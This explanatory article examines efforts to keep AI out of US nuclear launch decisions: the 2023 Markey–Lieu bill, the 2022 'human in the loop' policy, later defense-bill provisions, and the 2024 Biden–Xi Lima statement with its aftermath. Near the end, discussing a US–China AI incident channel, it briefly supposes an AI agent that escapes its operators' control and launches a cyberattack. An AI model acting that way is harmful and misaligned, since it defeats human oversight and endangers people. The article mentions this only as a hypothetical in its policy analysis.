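# Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions: the 2023 Markey–Lieu bill and the 2024 Biden–Xi statement

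## How a nuclear launch is decided, and what US policy said before the bill

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications a government uses to detect a nuclear attack and to order and carry out a launch. In the United States, only the president can order a launch. As the armed forces bring artificial intelligence (AI) into the systems around the president, politicians and officials have tried to put in writing that a human must make the decision. Two of their texts have drawn most of the attention. One is a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, which Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues introduced in Congress in April 2023. The other is a sentence on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House published in November 2024 after Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima.

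The Markey–Lieu bill never became law, and the Biden–Xi statement is not a treaty. What either could have added depends on how a nuclear launch is decided and what the United States had already promised in its policy.

### From the sensors to the crews

The first information about a possible attack comes from infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile launch, and large ground radars, which track whatever is flying toward North America. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that the whole apparatus includes 250 separate systems. A network called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the sensor data. It uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault or stray reflection in one kind of sensor does not by itself look like an attack.

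Two commands share this work. U.S. Space Command runs the sensors and the system that combines their data, while U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands the nuclear forces, is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning network. Senators raised this split in 2025 with Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to head STRATCOM. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he promised to keep working on it with his counterpart at Space Command.

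A worrying signal sets off a series of conference calls. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) traces them through an imagined Russian first strike. Officers first confer to judge the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, they move to a missile attack conference. These calls link the command centers with the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. A last conference oversees how orders are sent. The process can also stop partway, as it did in 1979, when a training tape error at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, led to a threat assessment conference and the officers went no further.

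How long the president has to decide depends on what he wants to do. A missile from Russian territory needs about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service notes in its briefing on launch authority that, according to some analysts, a president who wants to fire back before the warheads land would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review his options and choose. He can also wait and retaliate after the attack, since submarines at sea might well survive it. The United States has never renounced first use, so a president could also order a strike when no missiles are incoming, without that time limit.

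The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. He does not need the agreement of his generals or Congress, and they cannot overrule him. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises him and helps confirm that the order is genuine, but is not in the chain of command. Officers must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority, so in principle they could refuse an order that does not meet both conditions. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. When senators asked Correll whether the president should remain the sole authority, he answered only "Yes."

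A military aide stays near the president at all times with a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. To order a launch, the president picks one of these plans or, if there is time, asks STRATCOM to draw up an alternative. He then proves his identity to the Pentagon with codes from a card he keeps on him, a step that does not involve any review of his decision.

The Pentagon's command center and STRATCOM turn the order into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted text, and send it over several channels at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Crews compare the message with sealed codes they already hold. At least two people must confirm and act, and no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps alone. Most weapons also carry electronic locks, called permissive action links, which open only with an authorized code.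 Hays points out that their designers meant them to slow the process down. Commanders can call bombers back, but they cannot disable a land-based missile once it has left the silo.

### Where software already works

Computers have processed warning data since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defense network used radar data to track bombers and guide interceptors. The early-warning radars that followed filtered out clutter automatically, and by the 1970s warning satellites were using automated recognition to separate missile plumes from background heat. For half a century, then, the officers on the conference call have been judging sensor data that machines had already filtered.

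Most of what officials now describe extends that work. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that picks out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, and Hays reports that the military is exploring AI to tell real threats from space debris or solar reflections. In March 2025 Cotton (2025), then STRATCOM's commander, told senators in *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also said there were opportunities to bring machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture and that doing so would require data scientists, which sounds like a plan at an early stage.

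Correll has since taken over the command. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reported his speech to an intelligence conference in Tampa, where he said he wanted AI to flag signs of change before a human analyst could spot them, and space sensors and intelligence sources to be fused to detect threats better. He also described decision support, meaning software that sorts data, assesses threats or proposes options for a person who then decides. His examples were tools and wargaming systems that quickly model missions for the leadership. He said the country is "not where we need to be yet" on fielding new technology.

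In his 2025 written answers, Correll called for feeding "non-traditional sensors" into the attack-warning network. The existing warning satellites were formally certified for nuclear use, but much of the newer, more distributed hardware was not. Hays asks how officers should weigh lower-quality data from such sources, and how anyone can vouch for the result once AI tools help combine it. The more varied the data, the more the people on the call will depend on whatever combines it.

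For authentication and weapon locks, which come later in the chain, Hays discusses what AI might do, such as spotting anomalies, but cites no system that does it now. He adds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points. So the known and planned uses mostly come before the president's decision, where they affect what he hears and which options he sees.

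### "Human in the loop"

The main US policy is in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's public statement of nuclear policy. In it, the Defense Department committed to keeping a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must act, for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use.

"Executing" covers the message, the crews and the locks, while "informing" covers the sensors, the assessment and the menu of options, which is where the software is. Without the word "informing", the promise would have excluded nearly everything in Correll's speech. The promise is still loose, because it doesn't define which actions are "critical", and an officer who accepts a machine's conclusion with a click could count as a human in the loop. Hays warns that nominal oversight of this kind often fails under time pressure.

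The phrase gained some force before Biden left office. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reported that a White House framework of October 2024 prohibited, with no waivers, using AI to remove the human from these same actions. Congress then included a related policy statement in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The statement refers to "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision but has no equivalent of "informing". In March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, Cotton repeated the full 2022 formula, including "informing".

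Little public information has appeared since then. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on March 3, 2026 that there would be no formal posture review, and praised the declaratory policy of Trump's first term. The department is instead conducting a narrower "nuclear strategy review" of how many weapons it needs and which kinds, according to Liang (2026) in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* calls the 2026 National Defense Strategy "relatively light on details" about nuclear posture.

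In August 2026 the strategy review was still under way, and the 2022 document remained the last formal posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The previews officials gave that month dealt with other subjects. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports a turn toward limited strikes with tactical weapons, and perhaps less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Colby also spoke of a "relook at the employment guidance", the instructions under which commanders plan nuclear use. He said it had more to do with the responsibilities of STRATCOM's commander and the defense secretary's authorities. Such guidance could change a rule about humans and machines without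 much public notice, though nobody has reported that it did.

No later posture review has replaced or renewed the 2022 sentence, so it seems to stand by default. In Tampa, Correll said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions, according to GovCIO Media's paraphrase. That is a narrower promise than the one Cotton repeated, which also covers what informs those decisions, though the reporter may simply have shortened Correll's remarks.

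### The weapons directive, the commission and the allies

The Pentagon has a separate rule, Directive 3000.09, for weapons that pick their own targets. It defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) quotes that definition from the directive's November 2012 version and bases its ban on it.

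The definition fits a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever matches its programming, but it fits the nuclear chain less well. A ballistic missile flies to a target that people chose beforehand. Warning networks are not weapons, and neither are programs that rank threats or draft strike options for a general. Only a system that both chose the target and fired would clearly meet the definition. The directive and the posture review therefore cover different parts of the chain, and the gap between them is mostly decision support.

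In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that the United States state openly what was already its policy, that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", and ask Russia and China to make comparable pledges. The 2023 bill corresponds to the first part of that recommendation, though its sponsors wanted a law rather than an affirmation. The Lima statement corresponds to the second part, but only for China. Because the policy's wording covers only authorization, a president who personally ordered a launch on the basis of a machine's false alarm would still comply with it.

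In 2022, the United States, Britain and France used broader wording in a joint paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, pledging to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing their decisions on nuclear use. The State Department used almost the same language in the first version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued on February 16, 2023. The declaration was open to any government and said that states "should" maintain this control and involvement. When Markey and Lieu introduced their bill that April, the principle was already US policy and a public pledge to other countries, but it was not yet law.

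### Who is bound, and who can undo it

An executive policy, such as a posture review or a Pentagon directive, binds the people who work under the president and the secretary of defense. It does not bind the president, and the next administration can rewrite it without outside approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2023), the 2022 review superseded the 2018 guidance and announced the cancellation of a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile. By 2026, however, the Navy was acquiring that missile.

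A statute binds the executive branch, including the president, until Congress repeals or amends it or a court strikes it down. Repeal requires majorities in both chambers and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But lawyers dispute how far Congress can limit the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, because that authority comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief. Congress controls federal spending, so a bill on this subject may forbid spending on an act instead of forbidding the act itself.

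A sense of Congress is a passage in a bill that states an opinion and is not legally binding, even if the bill passes. The Senate text includes one stating that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. This passage is easy to mistake for the ban that follows it.

A readout is a government's own summary of a meeting. The other side does not sign it and may publish a different account. It creates no legal duty for either government, so a later leader can drop a position stated in it by no longer repeating it, without repealing a law or withdrawing from a treaty.

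## The 2023 bill: what it would have forbidden and what became of it

Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the House on April 26, 2023, as H.R. 2894, and Edward Markey introduced a nearly identical one in the Senate on May 1, as S. 1394. Both are titled the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023. Each contains a list of findings, a sense of Congress and a ban on spending. The spending ban, in Section 4, is the only part that would have prohibited anything.

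### From the findings to the ban

The nine findings give the sponsors' reasons for the bill and impose no duties, though judges sometimes consult findings when a law's wording is unclear. The list opens with the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, which the U.S. Senate text takes from the 2012 directive, though the Pentagon had replaced that version in January 2023. The sponsors then cite a rule from a weapons treaty, a line from the Pentagon's Law of War Manual on commanders' responsibility to reduce harm to civilians, and an argument by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. After these, they quote the 2022 posture review, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the State Department's political declaration. The list ends with the effects of a large nuclear war and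 the need for human control in nuclear command and control.

The treaty finding is the weakest of these. It cites the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and nuclear weapons are not conventional. The quoted rule comes from the treaty's protocol on mines and booby traps, which explains the phrase "any placement of such weapons". The rule illustrates the general principle that harm to civilians must not be excessive, but it doesn't show that an autonomous nuclear launch would break this treaty.

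The sense of Congress follows the findings and has two parts. In the first, the sponsors assert that using lethal autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control cannot properly comply with international humanitarian law. The second, which is not part of the ban, is the line people usually quote when they describe the bill: "any decision to launch a nuclear weapon should not be made by artificial intelligence". (The House version has "any nuclear weapon".)

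Section 4 does not use the words "artificial intelligence". It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapons system that lacks meaningful human control. The sponsors defined meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use. Both are required, so it would not be enough for a person to approve the targets but leave the timing to the machine.

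The sponsors borrowed the directive's definition of "autonomous weapons system" as it would stand on the day the bill became law, so the Pentagon could not have narrowed the ban later by rewriting its directive. The borrowed definition also meant that the ban and the famous sentence covered different things. It kept warning networks and decision support out of the ban, but a crude automatic trigger with no AI in it could fall under Section 4 if it picked targets and fired.

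### What a spending ban can do

"None of the funds" is a common opening for spending bans in American legislation. These bans work because the Constitution lets the Treasury pay out money only as Congress provides by law. The bill's phrase "obligated or expended" covers both stages of spending. Officials obligate money when they commit the government to pay, such as by signing a contract, and expend it when they pay. The ban applied to "any fiscal year", so it would have lasted until Congress repealed it, whereas many bans of this type run for a single year.

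The bill contained no penalty, no inspection or reporting duty, and no waiver for the president. Enforcement would have come from general budget law, mainly the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit or spend money that Congress has not made available. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, treats spending on a forbidden purpose as a violation of that act. The agency that spent the money must report the violation to the president and Congress. The officials responsible can lose their jobs, and those who broke the law knowingly and willfully face a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

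These penalties suit an improper contract better than a nuclear launch, because nobody would be enforcing spending law just after a machine had started a nuclear war. If the ban had worked at all, it would have worked years earlier, by influencing the lawyers and program managers who decide what to build. The wording is a little weak for that purpose. The heading of Section 4 refers to money to "deploy" nuclear weapons with such systems, while the operative sentence bars money to "use" such a system for launching or targeting. Pentagon lawyers could have argued that the bill still allowed research, construction and testing. Still, a program manager would have had a hard time justifying a system that would be illegal to use for its purpose.

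A president might also have challenged the ban as an intrusion on his powers as commander in chief. That argument seems weaker against this ban than against a law forbidding a first strike. Section 4 would have left him free to order any launch, as long as people controlled the weapon's targeting and firing. The conflict would have arisen only if he wanted to delegate the launch to a machine in advance, for example because he feared that an enemy would kill him before he could give an order.

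### Sponsors, committees and lapse

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, led the effort with three House members: Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican from Colorado. Senators Jeff Merkley, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren cosponsored the Senate bill. The sponsors called the legislation bipartisan, though no Republican senator signed on. In the sponsors' press release, Buck said that military use of AI can be appropriate, but that using it to deploy nuclear weapons without a human chain of command is "reckless, dangerous, and should be prohibited".

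Support in the House later grew to 26 of 435 members, 21 Democrats and five Republicans, according to the bill-tracking site LegiScan. The House sent its bill to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, and the Senate sent its version to its own Armed Services Committee. LegiScan lists no step after the referral for the House bill, and ProPublica's bill tracker lists none for the Senate bill. Efforts in 2023 to attach the measure to the annual defense authorization act did not make it law.

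Both bills were unfinished when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, so they lapsed. Reviving the ban meant introducing it again under a new number and starting over in committee. In the following Congress, several Democrats put nuclear launch bans into broader bills on military AI.

### Did Congress pass it, and did it matter?

Neither chamber of Congress voted on either bill, but some reports wrongly say that Congress passed the legislation in 2023. The cryptocurrency news site Crypto Briefing was still printing this in June 2026. The mistake is easy to make because the bill has had "Act" in its title since its introduction, and press coverage of a new bill often reads much like coverage of a new law. AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in a collection of AI laws and policies, has a stock label that describes the bill as "proposed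 and/or enacted" by Congress and "now defunct", which a hurried reader could take to mean a law that has since expired.

In 2023, Pentagon policy already required a human in the loop for nuclear launches, as the bill's sponsors said, but no statute required it.

The case for calling the bill pointless is stronger than its sponsors acknowledged. No senior official was proposing to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. The sponsors said in their release that the bill would "codify the Department's existing policy", but Section 4 would not have covered most of what informs the president's decision.

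The sponsors replied that they wanted to protect nuclear command and control from "any future change in policy" that let AI make launch decisions. Lieu said the bill would ensure human control over the use of a nuclear weapon "no matter what happens in the future". That is too strong, because a later Congress could repeal the law. But the basic point is right, and later events partly support it. The 2022 promise now seems to stand only by default, whereas a statute would not have needed renewing.

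There is no public sign that the Trump administration has tried to drop the requirement for human involvement in launch decisions. The bill therefore looks like protection against an unlikely change, with little downside because it would not have stopped any known program. That is a decent argument for passing it, but it also helps explain why the committees felt no urgency.

### Section 1638 and the word "requires"

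Congress eventually legislated on AI and nuclear weapons in Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. Lieu's office says that he and Markey authored the section. In it, Congress declares it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards listed are the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions on nuclear use.

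The statement of policy in Section 1638 is stronger than the sense of Congress in the 2023 bill because it is enacted law and states the policy of the United States rather than the opinion of Congress. Officials can cite it when they write directives, and members of Congress can quote it at hearings. But courts generally do not treat statements of policy as enforceable. Section 1638 also uses the verb "should" and doesn't cut off any funding.

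In 2026 Markey and Lieu said that the United States "already requires" human involvement. That accurately describes Pentagon policy but overstates the law. The statute endorses a principle of requiring human action but does not forbid a launch without it, and it covers only the execution of a decision, not what informs it. Three years earlier, they had themselves argued that a policy was not enough.

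(Section numbers start afresh in each year's defense bill. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill has its own Section 1638, which is about logins that resist phishing.)

### The launch ban in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

Congress returned to the subject in 2026 because of a wider fight over military AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pushing the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and clashed with the AI company Anthropic over the ethical limits it wanted to keep. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* describes the bills that followed, including ones from Senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand that would bar AI from launching nuclear weapons.

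The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would categorically prohibit the use of AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Most of the AI language came from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted that language into the base text, the version that members then amend. Slotkin told NOTUS that language gets into the base text only when both parties agree to it. If so, the ban would be much less contentious than anything Markey and Lieu had managed.

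The draft is broader than the 2023 bill in two ways and narrower in one. The committee did not limit the ban to weapons systems that select and engage their own targets, so it no longer fits awkwardly with Directive 3000.09. The committee also added detonation. But it left out targeting, which Gillibrand wanted to include and which Section 4 had covered for autonomous weapons systems. The new ban is closest to the widely quoted sentence from 2023, which had no legal force. The committee made that sentence's idea, that AI must not make the decision, the binding part of the draft.

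The nuclear ban is also stricter than the draft's rules for other weapons, which would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon directive that has never had a clear definition. The committee tried to clarify the phrase by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) summarizes the nuclear ban and the human judgment standard in a single sentence, so a reader might think that AI could launch a nuclear weapon given enough human judgment. The ban, as the Arms Control Association describes it, has no such exception.

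The Pentagon leadership's view of the ban is less clear. In January, months before the draft, Hegseth said he would judge AI models by whether they were accurate and useful for the mission, "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". He was objecting to limits set by companies, whereas a statute would change which applications are lawful. Shortly before the committee met, Vice President JD Vance told graduating Air Force Academy cadets to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war. Neither man was talking about nuclear launches, but neither remark suggests much desire for a fight over this provision.

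The larger bill has been held up by a dispute unrelated to AI. The committee sent it to the full Senate on June 15 as S. 4784 (reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats blocked it on July 14 because they objected to the war with Iran. Their party had written most of the bill's AI language. On July 23, according to the tracking site BillTrack50, the Senate withdrew the motion to take up the bill.

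The House had passed its own version, H.R. 8800, the day before, by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that House Republicans arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate, before sending the defense bill over. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until he got the SAVE America Act. The Senate committee's wording on the launch ban would become law only if negotiators for the two chambers kept it in the final bill, whether or not the House text has a matching ban. Negotiators can drop or soften even a provision that nobody openly opposes.

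In mid-October the House and Senate still had no common text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the House had passed with the Senate committee's. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was meanwhile urging Congress to include limits on military AI. On November 12 Democrats were trying to remove a measure on sharing weapons technology with Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026).

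As of December 5, 2026, the defense act does not appear to have become law, and the launch ban remains a committee proposal. Congress often finishes the act in December, so this could change within weeks. If the act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the ban will lapse with it, as the Markey–Lieu bill did two years earlier.

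## The Lima statement: what Biden and Xi affirmed and what followed

On November 16, 2024, two months before he left office, Biden met Xi in Lima on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions is a single sentence in the White House readout, which reported that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

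### What the two governments published

The sentence itself does not mention AI, but readers connect the two because of the sentences on either side. Just before it, the White House reported that the leaders wanted to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, building on earlier talks and on their support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. The White House then reported, in the sentence after it, that they wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

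China's government recorded the same point, so the White House is not the only source for it. In the Chinese-language readout, Xinhua's reporters Han and Yang end a long sentence about AI governance with 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which means roughly that the two sides should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese could also mean that they should keep to an existing decision to have humans control nuclear use, but the official English version rules out that reading. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints the English version next to the American text. The two nuclear sentences are almost identical, except that the presidents "stressed" the need in one and "affirmed" it in the other.

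The main Chinese readout omits the lines about AI risks and caution with military AI. Both lines appear in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), in which the ministry's spokesperson listed the nuclear point among the "common understandings achieved at the Lima meeting". Only Xinhua's two-sentence news item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), explicitly contrasts people with AI. It reports that the leaders want human control, "instead of AI", over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

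Neither leader signed the statement. Neither government defined "human control," offered inspections or an exchange of information, or proposed a date to discuss the subject again.

The Lima statement is also narrow in scope. Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France also covered the steps that inform and execute that decision. Neither readout mentions early-warning software, target selection or the advice that reaches a leader. The statement was therefore weaker than existing US policy, but China's endorsement was new.

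### How China came to agree

The US government had wanted an agreement like the Lima statement for at least a year. Before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, rumors circulated that they would announce a ban on AI in weapons, including nuclear warheads. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Biden's team came away with much less: both leaders recognized that AI carries risks they should address and wanted it to be safer.

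In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the three Western powers' 2022 commitment. Later that month American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first formal talks on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

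The months after Geneva were not promising. In July, Beijing suspended its arms control talks with Washington, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. In September, about 60 governments at a conference on military AI in Seoul endorsed a document that included human control over nuclear use. China attended but did not endorse it.

Beijing also has a broader objection to American proposals on nuclear risk. Its diplomats argue that the countries with the largest arsenals bear the main responsibility for disarmament, and that nuclear powers should give up first use, as China says it has. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, was still making both arguments at the United Nations two years later, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). A government with that view probably sees a request to copy a Western pledge as a way to avoid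 discussing disarmament and first use.

The form of the Lima statement may help explain why Xi accepted it anyway. It came out of the talks on AI, so China did not have to resume the arms control talks it had suspended. It did not require China to reveal anything about its forces or to adopt the longer Western formula. It committed China to something its leaders presumably wanted in any case, since a party leadership that guards its control over the military has little reason to give a machine control of its nuclear weapons.

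### What the headlines claimed

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the agreement was an important first step, according to The Public's Radio (2024). He also said that nobody had thought either country was about to hand control of its nuclear weapons to AI.

The Public's Radio described the Lima statement as the first time China had made this statement. That seems right if it refers to nuclear weapons specifically. China had already called for weapons systems to remain under human control in a 2021 position paper on military AI, but it did not single out nuclear ones. Nover (2024) wrote in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that the two powers had agreed on this for the first time, which is also accurate, although the position was new only for China.

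Most reporters wrote that the leaders had "agreed", which is accurate in the everyday sense because both governments published the same proposition and the Chinese ministry called it a common understanding. But it was not a legal agreement, and "pact" and "deal" are misleading because the two governments did not exchange obligations.

Reports of a ban depart further from the statement's text. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), the leaders agreed that neither country would turn over control to AI programs. That would be a promise about future conduct, whereas Biden and Xi had affirmed a need for human control. The headline of Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) is closer because it keeps the "should" and attributes the claim to the White House. Nover's headline is the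 least precise of the three. Most people would call a nuclear missile with AI in its guidance system an AI-powered nuke, but such a missile would not conflict with anything the two leaders affirmed.

### A restatement or a first step

Sullivan's remark that there was no immediate danger supports the sceptics. If neither country was planning to automate its launch decision, the statement did not stop anything. It would also be hard to catch a government that later changed its mind, because satellites can photograph missile silos but cannot show whether a person or a program makes the decision inside a command center. A promise that requires no change in plans and that nobody can check gives a rival little reassurance.

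The Biden administration called the affirmation "an important statement about the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine" and a sign that the two countries could work together responsibly despite their competition, Free Malaysia Today reported. Nover considered it "a big victory" for Biden, given that China had resisted arms talks for months. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the White House's readout largely repeated the previous year's, and that the nuclear sentence was the one notable development.

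The defenders have a point that China's agreement was hard to get. Beijing had turned down several chances to endorse this principle, and American officials could now quote China's own Foreign Ministry when they asked for more. But the statement would be a "first step" only if a second followed, and with Biden about to leave office, Trump would have to take it.

### After Biden

The statement's first test at the United Nations came in December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States voted against it and China appears to have abstained, so neither government supported a broader version of what Biden and Xi had affirmed a year earlier. These votes don't mean that either government rejected human control, since the resolution covered much more than the final decision to use nuclear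 weapons, and nuclear powers often oppose texts on how they run their forces.

Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025 and in Beijing in May 2026. After the Beijing summit, both governments announced a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". "Strategic stability" usually refers to a nuclear balance in which neither side is tempted to strike first. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) argues that here it concerned politics and economics as much as the military balance. The new trade board that came out of the summit seems to have left AI and military technology what the Council on Foreign Relations called "outside the room".

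The accounts of that summit also show why it matters that the Lima readouts match. The White House reported that the two presidents agreed that Iran should not have a nuclear bomb and that North Korea should give up its nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Chinese statements affirmed neither position. Someone who read only the American fact sheet would have thought the two sides agreed on both. In 2024, by contrast, Beijing itself published the point about human control.

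### The letter of September 2026

Xi was due in Washington in late September 2026. On September 15, Lieu and Markey wrote to Trump asking him to get Xi to commit China to "the same principle that the United States already follows", meaning that AI must not weaken nuclear safeguards or remove humans from decisions on nuclear use. They based the claim about the United States on Section 1638. IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026) quotes the letter at length and notes that the lawmakers did not accuse Beijing of having authorized AI to launch weapons and gave no details about Chinese launch systems.

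IANS's account of the letter does not mention Lima, which is odd because Xi had affirmed something very close to the requested principle less than two years earlier. Lieu and Markey may have thought a line in a readout too weak to count as a commitment, or they may have judged that Trump would be keener to win a new concession than to renew one Biden had won. Whatever the reason, the omission gave up an advantage, because a president who cites Lima can ask Xi to repeat and extend what he has already affirmed, which is easier than asking him to affirm the principle for the first time.

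The request in the letter went beyond what Xi had affirmed in 2024, because Section 1638 also covers nuclear safeguards that he and Biden had not mentioned.

### What Trump and Xi agreed instead

At the White House on September 24, Xi told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Taken literally, this applies to every use of AI, which makes it much broader than the Lima sentence. But the ministry's passage on AI does not mention nuclear weapons, and it presents the remark as Xi's own view, not a joint affirmation. A general principle is also easier to evade through interpretation than a specific one about launch decisions.

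The formal results were about communication. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a US–China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November 2026, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The list does not include human control of nuclear weapons, and its only item about nuclear weapons concerns Iran.

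The White House gave a matching account of the dialogue and the channel in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The quoted passages on AI do not mention nuclear command either. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese ministry continued to call it AI.

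It is premature to compare the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, as some people have. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Obvious candidates include an AI tool that misreads sensor data and raises a false alarm of a missile attack, and a cyberattack by an AI agent that has escaped its operators' control. These two incidents would require different officials on the line and leave them very different amounts of time to talk.

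The Chinese ministry also said the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", a less publicized result that may matter more for nuclear risk. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, called the ministry's one-page statement light on details and said the summit produced no major breakthrough. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management was an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

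A hotline can help two governments sort out a false alarm after it has happened, even if they agree on no principle, but it doesn't limit what either side automates. The Lima statement contains such a limit but gives officials no way to raise a concern about it. The new dialogue would be a natural place to combine that limit with a channel for communication, though neither government has put nuclear command on the dialogue's published agenda.

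Li spoke to the UN committee on disarmament three weeks after the summit. Xinhua's report of the speech does not mention AI.

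## What "human control" covers, tested on cases

A rule on human control can cover three things: the decision to use a nuclear weapon, the choice of targets, and the information behind the decision. Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision. The 2022 US policy also covers information, because it requires a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president. Most of the wordings proposed in Congress cover more than the Biden–Xi statement but less than the 2022 policy.

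### Where each wording falls

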